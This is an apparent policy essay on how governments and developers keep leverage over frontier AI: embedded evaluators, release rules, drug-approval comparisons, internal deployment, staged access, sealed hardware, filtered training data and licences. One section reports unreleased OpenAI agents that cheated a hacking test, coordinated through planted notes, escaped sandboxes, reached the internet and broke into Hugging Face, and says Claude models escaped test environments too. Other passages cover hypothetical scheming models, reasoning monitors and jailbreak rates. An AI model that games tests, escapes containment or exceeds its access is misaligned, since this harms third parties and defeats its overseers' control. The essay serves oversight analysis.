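| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and employees | A few models, selected tests and past records |
| Publication | METR's findings, with no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Set categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
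| May explain the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's first job at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, but welcomed the programme as a whole.

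In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list.

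Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce cannot publish its results about a model, including any faults it finds, while the model remains internal, which is when outsiders might still persuade OpenAI to hold it back. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI gave authority in 2024 to delay a release. The assessors can therefore warn people who could stop a launch, but all those people are inside OpenAI's own organisation.

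A delay in publishing can have the same effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers often give software companies such time, so that criminals don't learn of a flaw before customers have the fix. A delay makes less sense when the assessor finds that a model shouldn't be released yet, unless the developer also agrees to hold the release until the assessor publishes.

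Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The same is true of OpenAI and its assessors. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to be there, so the bank can't send them home. METR's only sanction is to leave and say why. That threat has some force because it would embarrass a company that had advertised the arrangement, though it has less if the company's customers don't much care.

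Gyges also objected to social ties between METR and company staff, which METR discloses. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI approves the staff, supplies the computing power and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

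Evaluators can schedule their work independently of launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models over the same month. A regular inspection like this still happens if a company releases nothing, and the company can't hurry it by announcing a release date.

### Who could stop a release?

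In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

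The power to go to court before release would give American officials more authority than they have under the June order. But they would have to prove an imminent catastrophe, probably using evidence the developer holds. The developer could launch the model unless the court acted first. Like Buytaert's test, that standard leaves officials little room to delay a release briefly while they find out more. The following month, Amodei proposed stronger government powers than those in the leaked bill.

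| Instrument | Who can demand what | When | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand information, access and corrections | Notice during development; enforcement since August 2026 | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office receives risk reports and incident notices from signatories | Around release and afterwards | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
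| US order of June 2026 | Nobody can demand anything; developers may offer a preview | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No |
| US and UK institutes' agreements | Testers get the access the developer has agreed to | Before and after release | No |
| California's SB 53 | The state can demand a framework, a release report and incident notices | At release and afterwards | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state will be able to demand much the same | From January 2027 | No |
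| METR at Anthropic | METR gets the access Anthropic has agreed to | Throughout development and use | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Each gets access within an agreed scope | During pilots, some lasting weeks | No, but an OpenAI board committee can |
| Leaked Anthropic bill (not law) | The government could ask a court to block a model | Once it had enough evidence | Yes, if it proved an imminent catastrophic risk |

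None of these makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval. Most give governments information, much of it at or after release. For a hosted model, that can be enough if another law lets a government act on what it learns, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. For an open-weight model, a risk report that arrives on the day the weights are published leaves officials very little to decide.

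### How often promises made for early approval ran late

Drug approvals show what happens when a regulator lets a company sell a product in return for a promise to test it further. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to give a drug for a serious illness "accelerated approval" on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. The company usually has to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit, but it can sell the drug in the meantime.

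In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on 278 such approvals. The required trials were unfinished for 104 of them, and for 35 of those (34 per cent) at least one trial was past its original completion date. Those 35 are about 13 per cent of all the approvals, but the count excludes trials that finished late, so the share with late trials must be higher. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue.

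Approving a drug can make the promised evidence harder to collect. Once doctors can prescribe it, patients have less reason to join a study in which they might get a placebo, so the trial may run late even if the company does its best.

The FDA could withdraw a drug if the company broke its promise to prove the drug's benefit, but patients had come to rely on some of these drugs. In 2010 it proposed withdrawing midodrine, a treatment for low blood pressure that it had approved in 1996, because nobody had produced that proof. About 100,000 Americans had filled a prescription for it the year before. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the FDA said the drug would stay available. The FDA still had the legal power to withdraw midodrine but had lost much of its ability to use that power. The same could happen to a government that wanted to withdraw a popular hosted model.

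Withdrawal was slow even when the evidence went against a drug. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit, and in 2020 FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug. The company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. A company that has already recruited patients and paid for a trial has much less to gain by stalling than a company that has only promised a trial.

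Some evidence suggests that an early start helps. *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* (Fashoyin-Aje et al., 2022), a paper by FDA cancer specialists, examines accelerated approvals of cancer drugs. When the trial meant to confirm a drug's benefit was already running at approval, the FDA typically confirmed the benefit after about three years, compared with more than five when it wasn't. Approvals for unsuccessful uses were also withdrawn sooner, after just under four years compared with more than seven. Some of the gap may exist because the companies were better organised or the drugs were easier to study.

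A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by asking to see the oversight working before release. The developer would show an inspector last week's logs rather than promise to keep them. It could also send a practice incident report and return the model to an earlier version while officials watched. These demonstrations require little foresight about what the model will do, so they are easier to write into a contract than a list of future dangers.

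The comparison with drug regulation fails in several ways. The FDA could impose its new condition because companies already needed its approval to sell a drug, whereas no instrument in the table gives an AI regulator that power. A confirmatory trial also answers a fairly narrow question about a product that stays the same, and then it ends. Oversight of a model has to continue as the developer updates it and users find new uses for it, so the share of late drug trials can't predict how often AI developers would break their promises.

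When the FDA takes a drug off the market, the remaining pills run out or expire. A company hosting an AI model can withdraw it faster, within hours if necessary, but published weights don't expire.

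## Is public release already too late to set terms?

An AI developer can use a new model internally long before releasing it to the public. By the time it is released, the model may have written much of its successor's code or broken into someone else's computers. A check at release can still set terms for customers, but it comes too late to prevent anything the model has already done.

### What a model does before release

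*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do part of their job is worth a great deal to the company. A company that automates some of its research can build a better model sooner, use that model to speed up research again, and pull away from its competitors.

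Competition also gives the company a reason to keep its best model private. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly for as long as they are in service. If a government's only power is to block public releases, it has no power over these systems.

Internal models may have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and more access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worry most about two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a model that secretly pursues its own aims works on its successor, or even on safety research, without anyone noticing. In the other, a company gains enormous economic and political power before the public knows the technology exists.

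There is better evidence that AI now helps to build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and it hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Code volume is a crude measure of research progress, and Anthropic says no system can yet design and build its own successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies agree, they will not release those models, and a check made at release will never cover them.

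Internal use also raises the price of oversight. In the earlier example, permission to release a model was worth 100 to its developer, which granted the government an oversight right and paid it 20. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 comes from using the model in the developer's own research, which needs no permission. The developer gets 60 even if the talks fail, so a deal adds only 60 to the combined total instead of 120. If they split that equally, the developer ends up with 90 and the government with 30, so the government pays the developer 10 instead of receiving 20. The government's legal power over the release has not changed, but the developer now needs the release much less.

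Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer developers access to energy and help with security in exchange for information about their internal systems. They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because "deploy" need not mean "release to the public". A developer could contest that reading in court, so a government is in a stronger position if the law explicitly covers internal use.

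### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face that July. OpenAI did much of the models' training and testing in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), many of which were supposed to keep AI agents away from the internet and from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except the date of the 27 June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

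| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the notes and the internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After the server fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and later rebuilds it |
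| 8 July | Agents regain contact with one another and with the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects intruders in its own network and connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test by finding the answers elsewhere. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI did sell, played a smaller part.

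A review before release would not have covered the main model, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. Even if reviewers had tested it, they might have seen much better behaviour, because OpenAI had run these tests without the safeguards from its public products. When it later added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

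OpenAI was training and testing these models, not using them for ordinary work, and the first unauthorised note appeared during training. A rule that took effect when a company began using a model for internal work might therefore also have come too late.

Earlier rules might not have helped much unless somebody had understood the warnings. One OpenAI team saw the agents' behaviour about six weeks before the break-in, but the people who handled the July security incident didn't know how significant it was. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report serious incidents, the company might not have considered anything serious enough to report until July. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, a blog post, proposes compulsory logs for untested models and outside auditors for all internal deployments. An auditor who saw the message board in May might have asked harder questions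 than the on-call staff did in June.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar incidents, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Several Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April, and Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now expects staff who receive a very severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible, but OpenAI made it and can change it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, so a state could at least use its general powers to investigate afterwards.

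### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop further AI development if they came to see it as too dangerous. He imagines an international ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. To enforce it, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that made the limit easy to evade, and let their rivals verify these measures. Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken such a ban, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

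| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones | |
| Limits on training | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods arrive, including heavier computing when a model runs |
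| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of punishment are weak | Society comes to depend on AI; world politics changes | |

Two of the five entries in the last column concern knowledge. Once researchers have published a more efficient way to train a model, nobody can take it back. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length two years from now could reach the same ability with about 11,000 chips at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 at the fast one. Inspectors who watch only large data centres could still catch the 11,000-chip run but would probably miss the smaller one.

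The other three concern "catastrophically dangerous" models. Barnett uses the phrase broadly, for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after modification. Containing such a model would be much harder than stopping its training, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Barnett would therefore act before such a model exists.

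A government could also threaten to stop a training run more credibly than it could threaten to switch off a chatbot, because the public would lose possible future benefits but not a service it already had. Barnett's ban, for example, would limit training but let people keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett's ratings are judgements that don't rest on measured thresholds. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI research by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. This follows if acting too late would be much worse than acting too soon, which someone less worried about catastrophe could reasonably dispute.

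The broad definition is also a problem for Barnett, who treats existing models as safe enough to keep running. If a model counts as dangerous once it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, it is hard to say how far today's models are from that point, given how much of Anthropic's development work they already do.

### Terms set too early can be wrong

A government that acts during training knows very little about the finished model. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government could change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, people and industries have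 adapted to the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

Even a thorough test of a finished AI model can go out of date, because the model's abilities can grow after release without any change to its weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace such gains to three causes. The first is computing power, which users can add by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by combining many of its attempts. One small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers used it this way.

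Better tools can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep system gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Once someone works out how to build such a system, the method can spread freely.

The third cause is access to things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or military equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using a thousand times more computing power in training would have. They admit that these gains are very hard to estimate when the assets are secret. If a defence ministry adds its own data to a model, neither the developer nor an outside evaluator can repeat the ministry's tests, so the ministry may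 be the only party that knows what the system can do.

If a developer and a ministry agree in March that a model needs no special controls because it can't plan a cyberattack, a new tool may have made that false by September, even though the ministry is running the same model file. A better term would record the tools, computing power and expertise the testers assumed, and require a new test when users have more. Goemans and colleagues see developers moving in this direction, increasingly asking what a person with given resources could get from a model in a given time instead of looking for the model's absolute limit.

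Goemans and colleagues would keep tests before release but add rules for cloud services, for agents, for systems built on top of models, and for the companies themselves. A rule that applies to a company can cover models the company never releases, and it doesn't depend on predicting what any particular model will do.

### Building capacity first and restricting later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) responds to the dilemma by proposing that governments avoid strict rules for now but spend almost any amount of money and effort preparing to regulate. That means hiring experts, testing models, requiring companies to report on them and protecting whistleblowers. Winter and Bullock stress that this takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably miss its chance to respond proportionately.

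Winter and Bullock base their case against early restriction on rules that became outdated. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model. That figure is disputed, but even several times as much would have been far below the limit. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, because amending a statute can take many months.

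Reporting takes less effort. The rule proposed under Biden's since-revoked order would essentially have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Winter and Bullock also back a bill to protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. Such a law might have helped any OpenAI employee who was worried in May, although there is no sign in OpenAI's account that anyone there wanted to go to the authorities.

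Barnett eventually wants much stricter limits than Winter and Bullock do, but recommends many of the same first measures, including compulsory reports on abilities and incidents, whistleblower protection and possibly permanent inspectors. They disagree about what to do next. Winter and Bullock think new technologies usually do more good than harm, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. Barnett thinks some steps are so hard to reverse that governments must be able to stop them beforehand.

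Information alone also won't stop a developer. A government might learn from its new reports that a model is dangerous and then need a year to pass a law, during which the developer would become richer and more useful to the public. Winter and Bullock's best answer is the "if-then" rule, a restriction that lawmakers pass now but that applies only if a stated condition comes true. This fixes the terms early and leaves the decision for later. The rule works only if someone can tell when the condition has been met, and Barnett argues that nobody can yet measure the conditions that matter most.

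The Frontier Act, a bill before Congress introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government act before release without a detailed trigger of this kind. According to the Center for AI Safety, the bill would allow the government to suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers development, the government could use it early enough, but officials might struggle to show that a half-trained model poses an imminent risk.

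### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed moving some checks earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block training runs as well as releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The wait is aimed at models much stronger than their predecessors.

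Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not develop it first, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough.

The wait would give evaluators time with a model before it could increase its developer's lead. By itself, it would give the government little leverage, because the developer could let the time pass and then proceed. If officials could also block the next training run, they would have time to find a problem and a way to act on it. They would also need to see how the company used its models internally, which is a good reason to have evaluators inside the company.

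Anthropic has begun a much shorter version voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. If there were six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI, as Häggström imagines, the 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 under the proposed law. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since researchers could keep working with the previous model.

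Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Because a company that waits much longer than its competitors loses ground to them, Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

But Anthropic's wait begins after training, and OpenAI's agents were already misbehaving during training. A wait of either 14 or 90 days would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The power to block risky training might have prevented it, if the government had known in May or June what OpenAI's own team had seen.

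David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models". Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

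That answer is true but doesn't deal with the cost. A better one is to limit the law to companies developing the most advanced models, as California does with its revenue threshold. A hospital that adapts a small model would then have no new duties. Sacks's objection would still apply to a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic, because the new company would have to pay for audits and evaluators with much less revenue.

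Anthropic's own position also invites suspicion, because a company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down. Responding to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes harm more likely and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

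The 60- to 90-day wait fits this suspicion less well than the audits do. It would first hold back the company with the strongest new model while others caught up. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead to foreign competitors that didn't have to wait. In his September essay, Amodei also called for the United States to coordinate with China on safety. Without that coordination, American companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a shorter wait.

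## Can leverage be made to last after deployment?

A developer or government can keep some leverage after deployment by releasing a model in stages, building limits into each copy, or agreeing to terms that let someone refuse later. Some of these measures barely slow down a determined user, while those that work well give whoever controls them power over customers who depend on the model.

| Device | Power it preserves | Who holds it | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
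|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Refuse or remove users | Developer | Defenders got nearly five months' head start in 2026 | Rivals catch up |
| Sealed hardware | Withhold the key that makes a copy run | Whoever issues keys | Commercial products exist | People with physical access have broken it |
| Chip licence | Refuse to renew the right to use a chip | Chip maker or government | Remote locks work on other machines | Older chips don't have it |
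| Filtered training data | None, but it limits what copies can do | Nobody | Experiments on small models | Retraining can restore the ability cheaply |
| Expiring licence | Refuse renewal | Regulator or developer | Long use in other industries | Officials extend it to avoid disruption |
| Bond | Keep the money after a breach | Government or third party | Long use in mining | The bond is too small |
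| Insurance | Refuse cover | Insurer | Little so far for AI | Insurers exclude the largest risks |
| Escrow | Release or withhold a copy or key | Third party | Common for ordinary software | Disputes over when to release it |
| Outside supervisor | Halt specified actions | Independent official | Bank supervision | The developer can leave the agreement |

### Staged access

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four stages during 2019: the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so OpenAI had little left to withhold for the last few months. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which makes it hard to tell whether the delay prevented anything. InfoQ (2026) reported that when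 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, online commenters recalled GPT-2 and asked whether the restriction was partly marketing.

The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build working attacks on its own. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure how well a model builds attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Anthropic could insist on this because the organisations wanted the model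 and couldn't get it any other way.

Anthropic's lead over other developers was short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected a rival to release a similar model in six to 18 months. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. OpenAI also kept the less restricted versions for vetted defenders, so attackers still had no easy way to get a model this strong.

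Z.AI announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model first, as Tse and colleagues describe. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety assessment and 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

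*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, but British government testers had also found open models' safeguards weak.

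A second comparison shows a similar delay. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already concluded in June that restricting such models was becoming pointless. But five months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix software. Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the slow part, and that defenders now struggle to check, report and repair them.

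Unauthorized users can also get around staged access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use it for attacks. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could shut the group out once it identified them.

The developer doesn't always control access alone. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House urged Anthropic not to let more organisations use Mythos Preview.

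### Sealed hardware and chip licences

A developer that supplies weights to a customer can encrypt them so that they run only inside protected hardware. When the customer starts the model, the chip sends a signed record of its identity and the software it is running. A key server checks the record and returns a key, which decrypts the weights inside the chip's protected memory. Someone who copies the encrypted file to another machine can't run the model without the key.

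If a model needs a new key every month to run, whoever issues the keys can stop it by refusing the next one. A customer-run model would then be nearly as easy to cut off as a hosted one. On a network with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry each new key in by hand.

Chip makers already sell hardware of this kind, mostly to reassure customers that a cloud company can't read their data. It protects less well against a customer who owns the machine and can open it. In October 2025, university researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors. They could then fake the record meant to prove that an Nvidia AI chip is running in protected mode. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these protections to resist physical attacks. Sealed hardware may therefore keep a bank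 from copying a model, but it isn't a reliable defense against a state.

In 2024, researchers at RAND described "offline licensing", in which an AI chip stops working after a set amount of computing unless its owner installs a new licence. This could give a government some control even over open-weight models, because the chip needs a licence whichever model it runs. But to stop one model on a chip, the government would have to stop every other model on it too, including harmless ones.

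Remote locks have worked on other kinds of machines. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine and sent some of it to Chechnya. The dealer locked the machines remotely, so the thieves couldn't start them. The thieves then reportedly looked for experts to remove the locks. Thieves would have a much stronger reason to try this with AI chips.

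Licensing also can't cover chips that companies have already sold without it. Published models can run on those chips until the chips wear out or become too slow to compete.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer that plans to publish weights can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, usually by filtering the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public experiment on tamper resistance. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training the most heavily filtered model, they removed the roughly 8 per cent of documents that contained several terms linked to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the model's knowledge of those threats without making it worse at other subjects. The model resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the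 kind of text they had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

Filtering limits only the information stored in the model itself. The same team found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, and that none of the defences they tried held up when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information.

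The *Deep Ignorance* safeguard resists 300 million tokens of further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker with suitable data and the skill to use it could still undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computing.

They found much the same in their own experiment on biological models, which developers typically publish. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The largest became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but stayed about as good on other proteins. Retraining on the missing data restored its performance for $47 to $79, and smaller models cost even less to restore.

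Two other teams tried to make filtering harder to undo, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These ratios compare the models before any tampering, so they don't measure how much computing an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

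Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured tampering directly. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They counted how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Method, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to restore the ability |
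|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million tokens |

With suppression, retraining took 20 times as much compute as with document filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model tested. If that trend continues, suppression might resist retraining better in the largest open models, which are hundreds of times bigger, but nobody has shown this. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because retraining took only 2.09 million tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text originally used to train the model.

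Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. They also doubt that it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on much of the same knowledge. Filtering may therefore do little against hacking, the danger that led Anthropic and Z.AI to delay their releases.

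A filter gives nobody leverage once the weights are public, but a developer can gain some by keeping a fuller version private. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that gathers dangerous knowledge in one part of a model. The developer can then publish the rest and offer the complete model only to trusted users, on conditions it sets.

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names data curation and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important measures for open-weight models, but warns that no current method guarantees safety. AISI also suggests that developers release a safer replacement for a harmful model so that people stop using the original sooner. A safer model might persuade a hospital to switch, but it won't persuade somebody who wants the harmful ability.

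### Licences that expire

A government that grants permanent permission has to take something away to regain its leverage. If the permission lasts only two years, the developer has to ask the government to renew it.

In the earlier numerical example, the developer stopped believing the government's threat to suspend a model once suspension would cost the public more than 10. Suppose it would cost 12. If the licence ends automatically and officials can't extend it on their own, the developer gets nothing without a deal. It will therefore grant the oversight right and pay the government 14.

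If officials can extend the licence with a signature, the developer expects them to, because leaving the model running costs only 10. The government then has to pay 35 for the right, the same as if the licence had no end date. An expiry date therefore preserves leverage only if the licence is hard to extend, which may leave the public without a useful service while the two sides argue.

Under US federal law, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. One reactor at Indian Point, a nuclear power station near New York City, ran for almost five years past its licence's original end date while regulators considered the application. The rule protects a business from a slow agency, but it also removes the pressure an expiry date would put on the business.

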